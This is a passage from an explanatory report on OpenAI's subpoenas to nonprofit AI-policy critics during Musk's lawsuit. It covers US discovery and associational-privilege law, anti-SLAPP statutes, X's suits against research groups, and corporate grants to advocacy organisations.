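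The judge had earlier allowed some discovery into Musk's attempts to acquire OpenAI, but the court said it was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". On 29 August, a magistrate judge blocked further discovery on the bid and on any involvement by Meta and Zuckerberg, saying it must wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

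The reported ruling was about Musk's bid and Meta. It overlapped with the subpoenas to the nonprofits, since request 9 was about the bid and requests 2 and 3 named Meta, but it did not decide whether OpenAI could ask Encode about its donors or SB 53. Some of OpenAI's critics overstated the ruling. For example, thezvi wrote that the judge had admonished OpenAI for how far it went in pursuing the kind of information it wanted from Encode. The ruling does show that a judge with no stake in the dispute thought OpenAI was using a limited permission to seek too much.

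### Dissent inside OpenAI

The most notable criticism came from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment. He wrote on X, in a personal capacity, that he was possibly risking his whole career by speaking and that "this doesn't seem great". He warned against OpenAI becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He agreed that Musk was "out to get us" but thought OpenAI could fight him with what was already public. He took no position on SB 53.

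Achiam compared the episode with OpenAI's worst internal scandal, over exit agreements that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, exposed in 2024. The agreements barred departing staff from criticising the company and threatened their equity if they refused to sign. OpenAI admitted the mistake and corrected it. Achiam concluded from the scandal that the company could lose the public's trust if it even seemed to be targeting "the little guy". He thought people misuse power through many small, borderline choices that nobody objects to, and he wrote his post to object.

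His account allows for an explanation other than deliberate intimidation. Timothy Lee, a journalist, said he had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. He thought OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, though he wasn't sure this was any better. Poor supervision of aggressive lawyers would explain the breadth of the requests, and even the Tesla Place theory, without anyone at OpenAI having decided to frighten Encode.

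Kwon's response makes the subpoenas harder to excuse as negligence. If outside lawyers had gone too far, he could have said so, withdrawn request 7 and apologised, much as OpenAI had done over the departure agreements. Instead, he defended the subpoenas as routine. His defence does not show what OpenAI intended in August, but from October the company's leadership had seen the requests and stood by them.

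### What discovery and the trial showed about Musk's money

Before the lawsuit went to trial in the spring of 2026, Gonzalez Rogers allowed OpenAI to attack Musk's motives. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) allowed OpenAI to present evidence that xAI competed with it, because Musk's "potential financial incentives" were "directly at issue". OpenAI could also raise his political activities insofar as he had tried to use political power to harm competitors. The order supports Kwon's view that Musk's interests were a proper subject for the case, but it concerned Musk's own motives and gave no support to the idea that the nonprofits shared them.

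On the eve of the trial, Musk dropped his fraud claims, leaving two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint (Fortune, 2026). The $97 billion bid came up again on 30 April, when his lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination. This opened the door to wide-ranging evidence about the bid, and the judge paused the trial to deal with it (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*).

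OpenAI won Musk's lawsuit on 18 May. After about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims, and the judge agreed (Fortune, 2026). They therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, or rule on its defence of "unclean hands", the rule that someone who has behaved badly in a matter may lose the right to a court's help with it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, that defence concerned Musk hiring away OpenAI's employees to build a rival, so a ruling on it would not have settled who funded the nonprofits.

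No public evidence from discovery or the trial shows that Musk funded any of the subpoenaed groups, apart from his old, openly acknowledged gift to the Future of Life Institute. This does not prove that he did not, because the groups withheld many of the documents and a donor can use intermediaries. But Musk was a party to the case, so OpenAI could demand his records directly, and any payment to Encode or The Midas Project should have left a trace there too. Asking him first would also have spared the nonprofits most of the burden.

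OpenAI still keeps a web page that sets out its case against Musk. On it, the company cites press reports of a "smear campaign" led by Musk and his intermediaries, and says there is evidence that he coordinated with Zuckerberg. The page does not name any of the seven nonprofits. If OpenAI had found that Musk paid any of them, it would have had good reason to say so there.

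## What the law lets a company demand from a nonprofit critic

A party to a federal lawsuit may ask an outsider for almost anything, and the legal limits matter once the outsider objects and the party tries to force an answer. Calvin therefore overstated his case when he wrote in his October thread that OpenAI "had no legal right to ask" for his messages about SB 53. Kwon was also wrong to write that subpoenas carry no penalties, because a judge can hold someone in contempt for ignoring one without an adequate excuse. Encode had to respond to OpenAI's demands, even if only to refuse them.

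### Rules 26 and 45, step by step

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to material that is relevant to a claim or defence in the lawsuit, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. The proportionality requirement has been explicit since 2015, according to Law360's *Does Rule 45 Protect Nonparties From Undue Burden?* (2018). Judges assess proportionality by weighing the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the evidence would help to settle the dispute, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. They must also limit a request if the party could get the same information more cheaply or conveniently from another source. Musk himself was such a source for much of what OpenAI wanted to know about him.

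Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs subpoenas, which have the same scope as other discovery. The lawyer who issues one must give every other party a copy before serving it, so Musk's lawyers should have seen the subpoena to Calvin before he did. The party issuing the subpoena must also take reasonable steps to avoid imposing an undue burden, and a judge can make it pay the recipient's legal fees if it doesn't.

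The recipient of a demand for documents then has 14 days to send a written objection, or less if the documents are due sooner. The objection is a letter to the other side's lawyers and needs no court filing. Potter Anderson's *The Basics of Responding to Third-Party Subpoenas in Federal Court* lists the usual grounds as privilege, relevance, and burden or expense. After objecting, the recipient has to produce the disputed documents only if a judge grants the other side's motion to compel. Calvin complained that OpenAI never replied to Encode's objection, but that silence left Encode free to withhold the documents it had objected to producing.

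A subpoena recipient who withholds documents as privileged must describe them well enough for the other side to assess the claim. This can be a lot of work for a one-person group such as The Midas Project.

The recipient can also go to court first by filing a motion to quash. A judge must cancel or modify a subpoena that demands privileged material, allows too little time or imposes an undue burden. By modifying it, the judge can narrow an overbroad request to the part that is defensible.

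These motions go to the federal court for the district where the recipient must comply. The place for handing over documents must be within 100 miles of where the recipient lives, works or regularly does business in person. For Johnston, that probably meant a judge in Oklahoma who was unfamiliar with the lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI, unless Johnston agreed to a transfer or the judge found exceptional circumstances.

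### Who pays for compliance

If a judge orders someone outside a lawsuit to produce documents, the order must protect them from "significant expense". In *Legal Voice v. Stormans* (2013), pharmacy owners challenging a Washington state rule had subpoenaed Legal Voice, a women's rights nonprofit that had worked on the rule. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the judge had to shift significant costs to the party that wanted the documents, and that $20,000 was significant. But it refused to sanction the pharmacy owners, because losing part of a dispute over a subpoena does not prove that a party acted unreasonably in serving it.

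Courts differ about which costs count. According to a discussion of the same provision on U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, many courts include the labour of finding and reviewing documents, and sometimes lawyers' fees for checking them for privileged material. The protection technically starts only after the outsider has objected and the other side has moved to compel, according to the same discussion. Fees for fighting the subpoena are harder to recover because they are not a cost of complying with it.

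### The right to keep an association private

Any outsider to a lawsuit, including a bank or a software supplier, can object that a demand for information is irrelevant or unduly burdensome. Advocacy groups can also invoke associational privilege, the First Amendment protection against forced disclosure of a group's members, donors or internal strategy.

The legal protection for a nonprofit's membership list comes from *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama's attorney general had sued to expel the civil-rights organisation from the state, and a state judge ordered it to hand over its membership lists. The NAACP produced other records but refused to name its ordinary members, and the judge fined it $100,000 for contempt. The NAACP had evidence that members whose names became public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Alabama had no interest strong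 enough to justify the demand. The justices recognised that people might leave the NAACP if the state could find out who belonged, even though Alabama had not banned anyone from joining.

The NAACP had unusually strong evidence of reprisals, and courts later had to decide how much a group without such evidence could withhold. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court considered California's requirement that charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors. The state promised confidentiality but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of these filings on its website. It also rarely used them to begin investigations. The justices voted six to three to strike down the requirement for all charities, including those whose donors had nothing to fear. They held that a state does not have to choose the least intrusive method but must tailor its demand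 narrowly to its need, which California had not done when it collected every charity's major donors because a few names might prove useful.

Both cases were about demands by a state. The First Amendment restrains government, but it can also protect critics from a company's subpoena, because the company cannot enforce the subpoena without a judge, and a judge's order is an act of government. In the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, Fisher (2010) noted that the privilege applies even when every litigant is private. He cited, among other decisions, *Adolph Coors Co. v. Wallace* (1983), in which the brewer Coors had sued organisers of a boycott of its beer. That case came from the same federal district as Musk's lawsuit.

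*Perry* is the most useful precedent for Encode. Two same-sex couples challenged Proposition 8, the 2008 initiative that ended same-sex marriage in California. They demanded every communication about the measure between its official sponsors and any third party, including members of the public and the media. Both sides understood the request to cover the campaign's internal discussions of strategy. The trial judge reviewed 60 sample documents and ordered the sponsors to hand over 21. The Ninth Circuit reversed the order, using a two-stage test.

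At the first stage, the group must show that disclosure would plausibly lead to harassment, drive away members or otherwise discourage people from taking part. It doesn't need much evidence. A member of the campaign's executive committee declared that he would write less freely in future and might not sponsor an initiative again. Fisher thought the sponsors' evidence lacked detail but accepted it.

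At the second stage, the party that wants the documents must show that the information is highly relevant to the lawsuit, a stricter test than ordinary relevance under Rule 26, and that it is unavailable elsewhere. The request must also be carefully tailored. The judge then weighs the need for the documents against the harm to the group, taking into account the importance of the lawsuit. The couples' request met the ordinary relevance standard but still failed, because they could get much of what they needed from the campaign's public messages and from expert witnesses.

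The privilege has limits that matter for AI groups. It covers private discussions of strategy and messages among the core people who devise them, but not appeals to voters or letters recruiting supporters. A judge may let a group remove names from those appeals and letters. Fisher attached to his opinion one sponsor's letter urging "friends" to work for the measure, as an example of an unprotected communication.

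Groups that opposed Proposition 8 soon needed the same protection. In March 2010 the trial judge ordered Equality California and a campaign run by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) to produce documents, although neither was a party to the lawsuit. They appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which dismissed the appeal because they had not first defied the order and been held in contempt. But the court made clear that a core group can include people from several organisations. The ACLU of Northern California welcomed this protection for coalition partners, then handed over its documents so that the case could move to a decision.

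Judges have used *Perry*'s standard in other political disputes. In *Feldman v AZ* (2017), an election case, a federal judge in Arizona set out the standard and denied the state's motion to compel.

### What *First Choice* added in 2026

On 29 April 2026, the Supreme Court again strengthened nonprofits' protection against governments. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centres, for records that included its donors' identities. The justices unanimously found that the subpoena injured the nonprofit as soon as the state issued it, before any court had enforced it (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, 2026). The nonprofit could therefore sue in federal court without waiting for a state judge to order compliance (Ropes & Gray, *Supreme Court Reinforces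 Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge*, 2026).

The Supreme Court's holding in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) concerned standing, the right to bring a case, and its judgment sent the dispute back to the appeals court for further proceedings. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* (2026) described the holding more broadly, reporting that the justices found a likely First Amendment violation.

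The decision would not have let Encode sue OpenAI. First Choice relied on a civil-rights statute that applies to people who act with a state's authority, and a private company's lawyers ordinarily do not have that authority. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) describes the ruling as a new tool for recipients of government demands.

The reasoning in *First Choice* could still help a nonprofit at the first stage of *Perry*. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that demands for donors' names can chill association even if only officials will see the names, according to Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026). Companies often answer privacy objections by promising that only their lawyers will see the documents. The ruling strengthens a nonprofit's reply that its donors may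 be deterred anyway.

### Which of OpenAI's requests would have survived?

No judge is known to have ruled on OpenAI's requests to Encode, so the outcomes given here for four of them are predictions based on Rule 26, Rule 45 and *Perry*.

| Request | Connection to Musk's lawsuit | Main objection | Probable result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contacts with Musk and money from him | OpenAI's claim that Musk was harassing it | Musk could supply the same records | Survives in a narrower form |
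| All funders | Only those linked to Musk | Donor privacy | Fails, except for money linked to Musk |
| OpenAI's governance | It is the subject of the lawsuit, but Encode's files add little | Burden and private strategy | Fails |
| SB 53 | None, unless Musk was involved | Irrelevance | Fails, except for Musk's involvement |

Grimmelmann, the Cornell law professor, criticized even the request about Musk. He told Field that it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would be relevant, especially when the links looked so speculative. Page, the former litigator who opposed the restructuring, thought OpenAI had a right to evidence of harassment by Musk, provided its requests were narrow and well founded. Page seems right about relevance, because secret payments to critics could have been part of the harassment that OpenAI alleged in its counterclaims.

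Timing was a bigger problem. Malay Mail (2025) reported that when OpenAI sought documents about Musk's bid, his lawyers argued that the documents were irrelevant to that phase of the case. The magistrate judge postponed that discovery and might also have postponed questions about Musk's payments to nonprofits.

If the question was timely, Encode would have had trouble calling it a burden, since by its own account a short denial would have fully answered it. A judge might have told OpenAI to check Musk's records first, but money that passed through an intermediary might be easier to find in the recipient's records.

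OpenAI has a weaker legal case for the part of these requests that named the Future of Life Institute. It asked for Encode's communications with the institute about OpenAI, whether or not they involved Musk. If the two groups were planning a campaign together, the protection for coalition partners could cover those messages.

OpenAI's best argument for its demand about funders is that a simple list would have satisfied it, and a judge could have let only OpenAI's outside lawyers see the list. Fisher accepted that such restrictions reduce the harm to a group but held that they don't remove it. Documents can also move between lawsuits. In May 2026 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to produce testimony from the Musk case for use in copyright suits against it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026). That testimony came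 from executives, and a judge would treat a charity's donors with more care, but a donor who works in the AI industry might not want to rely on that.

The request also resembles the rule that failed in *Bonta*, because the request covered every donor to find one. OpenAI could have asked Encode to disclose any money from Musk, his companies or anyone acting for him, and to confirm under oath that it had received no other money from them. That would have answered the question about harassment without exposing the other donors.

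The request about OpenAI's governance looks much like the one that failed in *Perry*. Fisher considered the rationality of Proposition 8 mainly an objective question that did not require the campaign's private messages. Similarly, whether OpenAI's restructuring was lawful did not depend on what Encode thought of it, and OpenAI already had its own records.

Privilege would not protect everything, though. Johnston's emails to reporters and most of his conversations with members of the public were not discussions among a core group of strategists. To keep those from OpenAI, he would have had to argue mainly that they were irrelevant and that producing them was too burdensome. Those objections were strong, but they would not hold OpenAI to the tougher standard in *Perry*.

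The demand for everything on SB 53 is the easiest to reject, because a bill on safety disclosures had no bearing on Musk's claims about OpenAI's founding promises and corporate form. Lawyers start broad and negotiate, as Kwon points out, so a small part of the demand would probably have survived. A judge could have struck everything except the clause about Musk's involvement.

Encode would also have had a good privilege claim for its plans on the bill. In *Perry*, Fisher quoted an earlier motor fuel case in which the plaintiffs wanted trade associations' evaluations of lobbying strategy. The judge in that case thought disclosure would give the plaintiffs an unfair political advantage, and he protected the associations' lobbying as well as their planning. OpenAI stood to gain the same kind of advantage over Encode. Since the privilege also protects industry groups, OpenAI could use it if a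 critic demanded its lobbying plans.

The Midas Project might have had to argue its case in Oklahoma, which is in the Tenth Circuit rather than the Ninth. The result would probably have been similar, because the Tenth Circuit had already applied the privilege between private litigants in *Grandbouche v. Clancy* (1987). It looked in much the same way at whether the information was relevant and whether it could be obtained from less intrusive sources.

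### California's anti-SLAPP law

A strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP) is meant to punish or deter speech. Section 425.16 of California's Code of Civil Procedure lets the target ask a judge to strike the claims early.

The defendant must first show that the claim arises from protected activity, such as a statement to a legislature or a public comment on a matter of public interest. The plaintiff must then show that the claim is legally sound and that there is enough evidence to win if a jury believes it. The judge does not decide who is telling the truth. If the plaintiff fails, the judge strikes the claim and orders the plaintiff to pay the defendant's legal fees. The motion also normally halts discovery, so a small group can avoid one of the most expensive parts of a lawsuit.

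California's anti-SLAPP law lets courts strike legal claims, but OpenAI made no claim against Encode. It only subpoenaed Encode for evidence in a dispute to which Encode was not a party. A California appeals court drew this distinction in *Tendler* (2008), holding that the law did not apply to subpoenas a rabbi had used to try to identify anonymous bloggers. If OpenAI had sued Encode over its lobbying for SB 53, Encode could have used the law and would easily have passed the first step.

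California has separate protections against subpoenas issued by its own courts. Section 1987.1 lets a judge cancel or modify a subpoena to protect people from unreasonable or oppressive demands, including invasions of privacy. Under section 1987.2, the judge may award legal fees if the subpoena was oppressive or if someone opposed the motion to cancel or modify it in bad faith or without substantial justification. After *Tendler*, the legislature required judges to award fees to anonymous internet speakers who defeat an attempt to identify them through their internet provider for a lawsuit in another state, if the party seeking their names can't make a basic case for its claim.

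These sections would not have helped Encode either, since OpenAI's subpoenas came from a federal court and Rule 45 governed them.

The anti-SLAPP law is weaker in federal court. The Ninth Circuit lets defendants use it against claims under state law but not against federal claims. If a defendant challenges the plaintiff's evidence, the judge must usually allow the plaintiff a chance at discovery before ruling, so the motion no longer reliably spares the defendant the cost of discovery. In *Gopher Media v. Melone* (2025), the Ninth Circuit also ended the right to appeal immediately when a judge denies the motion. Other appeals courts limit these laws further. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, decided in 2019 that Texas's anti-SLAPP law does not apply in federal court at all.

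### X's lawsuits against two research groups

Musk's X Corp. sued two nonprofit critics in 2023, one in California and one in Texas. The choice of court seems to have made a large difference.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate had published reports on hate speech and misinformation on X. In July 2023 X sued the center in federal court in San Francisco and claimed that the reports had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. X alleged that the center had broken the platform's terms of service by scraping posts and had wrongly used another company's login to reach data. X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to identify false statements.

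Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the whole case in March 2024 and struck the state-law claims under section 425.16. He wrote, "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech." A company can have a real grievance about scraping, but X sought damages for how advertisers reacted to what the center had published. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

In November 2023, X sued Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, in federal court in Fort Worth. Media Matters had reported that advertisements for major brands appeared beside pro-Nazi posts. X accused it of manipulating the platform to produce those pairings and of presenting them as normal. This claim was more serious than the scraping claim because it alleged that the report misled people. Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the case in August 2024, and Media Matters could not use an anti-SLAPP motion in that court.

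X also demanded information about Media Matters' donors, and O'Connor ordered the group to produce it. In October 2024 the Fifth Circuit paused that order because the demand was probably out of proportion to the needs of the case. The ruling suggests that Rule 26 can protect donors even when the nonprofit is the defendant. OpenAI's critics, who were not parties to Musk's lawsuit, would have had an even stronger argument that the demands on them were disproportionate.

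X, which brought these lawsuits, became part of a frontier AI business when Musk's xAI acquired it in an exchange of shares in March 2025. X filed both lawsuits before the merger, and neither was about AI policy, so they are better evidence of how Musk treats critics than of how xAI does. They also complicate his position in the dispute with OpenAI, which Calvin and others accused of using the courts to intimidate nonprofits.

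### Winning an objection and affording one

Media Matters won the argument about its donors but was still in serious financial trouble. The *New York Times* reported in July 2025 that the group had run up about $15 million in legal fees over roughly 20 months of disputes with X and government officials. An organization as small as The Midas Project could not have kept up that spending for nearly as long.

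A subpoena costs the recipient far less than a lawsuit, and the objection letter is the cheapest part. But someone has to know that a letter is enough, what to put in it and when it is due. If the 14 days pass without an objection, the group may lose the right to make arguments that would have won. Most people who receive a federal subpoena at home will want a lawyer to explain this.

Cost-shifting helps the recipient least when a company drops its demand early. OpenAI never filed a motion to compel Encode, so no judge had occasion to make OpenAI cover Encode's expenses. If Encode had paid for its lawyers, it could have asked for sanctions, but only by starting another dispute and showing that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable steps. A company can therefore send a demand that a court would reject, drop it after the recipient objects, and leave the recipient to pay its own legal costs.

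Most reforms have dealt with lawsuits, not subpoenas. The European Union adopted an anti-SLAPP directive in April 2024, prompted partly by the lawsuits pending against the Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia when a car bomb killed her in 2017. Member states had until May 2026 to write it into national law. The directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element. It lets courts dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, make the claimant deposit money for the defendant's costs, and penalise abusive claimants. It also lets EU-based people and organisations seek compensation at home if a claimant from outside the EU brings an abusive case against them in a foreign court. A European group that a company like X sued in Texas might use that provision, but it would do little for a group that had only received a subpoena.

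More than ten US states have adopted versions of a model anti-SLAPP law that the Uniform Law Commission published in 2020. A federal law would do more, since it could apply in courts like the one in Fort Worth. Representative Jamie Raskin introduced such a bill in 2022, but it did not pass.

The District of Columbia's law comes closer to the problem Encode faced. It allows a special motion to quash a subpoena for someone's identity in a case arising from advocacy on a public issue, and a judge may award legal fees to the winner. Congress would have to act, or the federal rules would have to change, to extend that idea to donor lists and private strategy and apply it in federal court.

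Grimmelmann's suggestion that OpenAI offer to pay the nonprofits' legal fees could also become a rule. The rule could require a party that subpoenas an advocacy group that isn't part of the lawsuit to pay a reasonable amount for a lawyer's review, even if the party later drops its requests. Companies would object that this would also subsidise a front group that was hiding a competitor's money. A judge could order such a group to repay the fees if the documents showed that it had lied.

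## 2024–2026: grants, partnerships and undisclosed sponsorship of civil-society groups

On 2 October 2025, the day the Future of Life Institute received its subpoena, OpenAI was also accepting applications from nonprofits for a share of $50 million. Like a subpoena, a grant can affect what a group is willing to say about the company behind it. Undisclosed funding can also make a company's argument appear to come from someone else.

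### What tends to follow a corporate grant

In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) looked for these effects in US federal rulemaking, which leaves unusually good records. Before adopting a rule, a federal agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments. The economists collected 981,232 comments that organisations submitted between 2003 and 2016. They matched these with tax filings that list every grant above $5,000 from foundations linked to large US companies.

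The economists tested whether a company and a nonprofit commented on the same rule more often when the company had given the nonprofit money that year or the year before. They compared each pair with itself over time. Companies tend to give to groups they already agree with, so simply comparing grantees with other nonprofits would prove little. For example, a drug company and the medical charities its foundation supports may comment on the same health rules even without the grants.

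They also compared the comments' wording. Their software turned each comment into a list of numbers that reflected its vocabulary, with extra weight for unusual words, and measured how closely two lists matched.

| Outcome | Change associated with a recent grant | Caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company and nonprofit comment on the same rule | 76% more likely | The average is only 0.175% of possible pairs in a year |
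| Similarity of their comments | Up 6.1% of a standard deviation | A small effect, and only weakly significant |
| Similarity of the agency's final discussion to the company's comment, if a grantee also commented | Up 16% of a standard deviation | Shows attention to the company, not a changed rule |
| Agency's citations of the company, if a grantee also commented | 33% more | Covers only agencies that often name commenters |

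Under the strictest controls, earlier grants predicted joint commenting, but grants made in the year after a comment did not. A general affinity between company and charity is therefore a poor explanation. Bertrand and her colleagues concede that a company might still give just when a rule comes up on which the two happen to agree, though they doubt that companies could time their gifts so precisely.

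Direct evidence sometimes shows that money bought a group's position. Fisman's summary of *Hall of Mirrors* describes a Florida power company that gave the state's NAACP conference $225,000 while both opposed stronger energy-efficiency standards. The conference's director later said it was clear that "if we wanted the money", the group had to support the utilities.

The statistics alone support a weaker conclusion, because they are better evidence that grants affect which nonprofits speak up than that grants change what nonprofits say. The economists also tested whether grantees used a donor's vocabulary to argue against the donor. They found no sign of that, but the same test also found no sign that a grant made the donor's and grantee's tone more alike.

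Even a sincere comment can mislead an agency into thinking that two independent organisations agree, when one has paid for the other's staff time. But *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3% of giving by large companies' foundations may be politically motivated, so without other evidence, any particular grant is probably ordinary charity.

### OpenAI's commission and its $50 million fund

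OpenAI's grants deserve more suspicion than that average suggests, because the company set up the programme while it needed public support for its restructuring. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits and labour organisations petitioned California's attorney general to stop the restructuring. A week later OpenAI named the members of a commission to advise on its future philanthropy. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*, thought the timing suggested the commission was only partly about philanthropy.

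The commission's members included Dolores Huerta, the labour organiser, and Robert Ross, who had helped lead the health insurer conversion that created the California Endowment. The endowment was the kind of separately governed foundation that Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation held up as a model. Chris Lehane wrote that OpenAI's board would use the commission's advice "well before the end of 2025". The company had to finish restructuring by the end of that year to receive a $40 billion investment in full.

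The commission held forums across California. OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025) counted more than 500 participants from over 100 organisations in the listening sessions and said they represented more than seven million Americans, though most of those people were not consulted directly. In non-binding advice, the commission recommended a community fund, more transparency and a clearer separation between OpenAI's charitable mission and its commercial interests. OpenAI created the fund, but the charity and the company still shared nearly all their directors in January 2026. The commission had disbanded by then, so it could not press for the separation it had recommended.

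OpenAI announced its $50 million People-First AI Fund in July 2025 and took applications from 8 September to 8 October. The attorneys general cleared OpenAI's restructuring later in October, and on 3 December the foundation named 208 recipients of $40.5 million. Nearly 3,000 organisations had applied, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. While the attorneys general were deciding, thousands of nonprofits were waiting to hear whether OpenAI would fund them, and each had a reason to avoid annoying it. No public document shows that OpenAI planned this, and the dates also fit a charity trying to spend its first budget by year-end.

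The eligibility rules left out many of the company's best-known critics. Applicants had to be American charities with yearly budgets below $10 million, and OpenAI said it would primarily consider those above $500,000. The Future of Life Institute was too big and The Midas Project was probably too small. Grants also could not be used for regranting, which is much of what the San Francisco Foundation does. These rules are common for programmes aimed at local charities, but the fund's three subjects were AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity, so a group that mainly scrutinised AI companies had little to apply for.

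The grants were unrestricted, and nothing suggests they limited what recipients could say about OpenAI. PICO California, a member of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, received $450,000, more than twice the average grant of about $195,000. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not simply exclude its critics.

Critics of the programme mostly objected to its size and to who controlled it. Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation, called the first round "an embarrassingly small amount of money", and Catherine Bracy of the nonprofit TechEquity described the OpenAI Foundation as "a glorified corporate social responsibility program". The $40.5 million was about 0.03% of the foundation's assets. A private foundation must usually pay out 5% a year, but the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so this requirement doesn't apply to it. Most of its wealth is in OpenAI stock, so it would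 have had to sell shares or borrow to spend 5%.

Critics called a separate $2 million OpenAI programme for research on AI's harms "grantwashing". Some observers said it would give researchers conflicts of interest without funding work on the largest risks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy, which reported these criticisms in January 2026, did not name any group that had turned down OpenAI's money.

The foundation has since given the remaining $9.5 million mainly to health organisations, along with a grant to the Lenfest Institute for Journalism to train local reporters in using AI. It also promised at least $1 billion across all its programmes over the following year, which is less than 1% of its assets.

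A new $50 million round of OpenAI Foundation grants took applications until 15 July 2026. It covers community services, the arts and local journalism, according to the foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026). Applicants must show a "genuine interest" in exploring AI but do not have to use OpenAI's products. Some regranting organisations can now apply, but they face stricter terms and cannot receive unrestricted money. The journalism grants raise a new problem, because a local newsroom may have to report on OpenAI while hoping for a second grant from its foundation.

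### Teachers' unions and parents' groups

Like OpenAI, other AI companies give money to groups with influence in policy fights. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, one of the two large US teachers' unions, announced a $23 million academy to train teachers in using AI, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The partnership was public, and teachers need training if their pupils are already using chatbots. But the union also advises lawmakers on what technology belongs in schools, and the three companies funding the academy sell AI.

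Google and Meta have much older relationships with parents' and online-safety groups. According to The Next Web's *Meta and Google fund the kids groups they cite back at regulators*, both companies have funded the National PTA (the main American association of parents and teachers), the Family Online Safety Institute and ConnectSafely. When one of the companies introduced a safety feature for teenagers, a group it funded would supply a favourable quotation, which the company would later cite to regulators as expert support. The announcements did not mention the funding. Meta says its website and the groups' websites disclose it.

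That makes the sponsorship public, but someone who reads only the quotation still can't tell that Meta pays the organisation. The funding doesn't show that the praise was insincere, since an online-safety group may well like a new parental control. In February 2026 the National PTA told members that it would not seek to renew its funding from Meta, after evidence emerged in a Los Angeles trial about the company's own research findings on Instagram and teenagers' mental health. The association had worked with Meta for about 15 years.

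### Meta and the Digital Childhood Alliance

Meta has never clearly acknowledged funding the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of conservative groups that wants app stores to check users' ages. This policy would put much of the work and legal risk on Apple and Google, which run the two largest app stores, rather than on Meta. By summer 2025, Utah, Texas and Louisiana had passed such laws, and Meta had lobbied for the ones in Utah and Louisiana.

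In July 2025 Bloomberg, citing three people familiar with the arrangement, reported that Meta was helping to fund the alliance. According to the article as republished by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), neither Meta nor the alliance directly answered the question about funding, although Meta said the two had collaborated. The alliance's director said it included more than 100 organisations and child-safety advocates.

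Three sources and two evasive answers make it likely that Meta funded the alliance, but the amount is unknown. An opinion article in Deseret News (2025) presented the funding as an established fact that "changed everything" about the group. The funding should change how legislators treat the alliance's claim to speak for parents, especially since the alliance wrote the model legislation that the federal App Store Accountability Act follows, according to Pixel Envy's *Lobbying Firms Funded by Apple and Meta Are Duelling on Age Verification*. But it doesn't show that the member groups hold their views because of Meta. Facebook's consultants made the same weak inference from funding to motive when they linked Soros's grants to the campaign against the company.

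The App Association, a trade group that Apple backs, ran advertisements in four states claiming that pornography websites supported the age-check bills. The adult industry's main lobby said it was not pushing for the bills.

By June 2026 the dispute had become part of the fight over AI law. Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group that opposes a separate children's safety bill, said in its *Statement* (2026) that Meta had dropped its own opposition to that bill after reports that the White House was combining it with the App Store Accountability Act and a measure to override state AI laws. The group said Meta had lobbied for the other two measures. If the package is as reported, a legislator who trusts the alliance as a parents' group could end up voting for Meta's position on AI as well.

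### Paid influencers and anonymous accounts

Build American AI is the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposed Alex Bores. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group launched in October 2025 and planned to advertise in favour of federal rather than state regulation. The group is a 501(c)(4), so it does not have to disclose its donors.

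In spring 2026 a marketing agency called SM4 offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 a video to talk about China and AI on behalf of Build American AI. *The Influence Machine*, which draws on Taylor Lorenz's reporting for WIRED, describes sample scripts about China taking American jobs. One script ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" The agency wanted creators with "left-of-center" audiences, and the videos did not reveal who was paying.

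The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) called the campaign deceptive, but it may have been legal. Federal consumer-protection rules generally require influencers to disclose payment for promoting a product. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found no federal regulation that requires disclosure of payment for political support on social media, and only a few states have such a rule.

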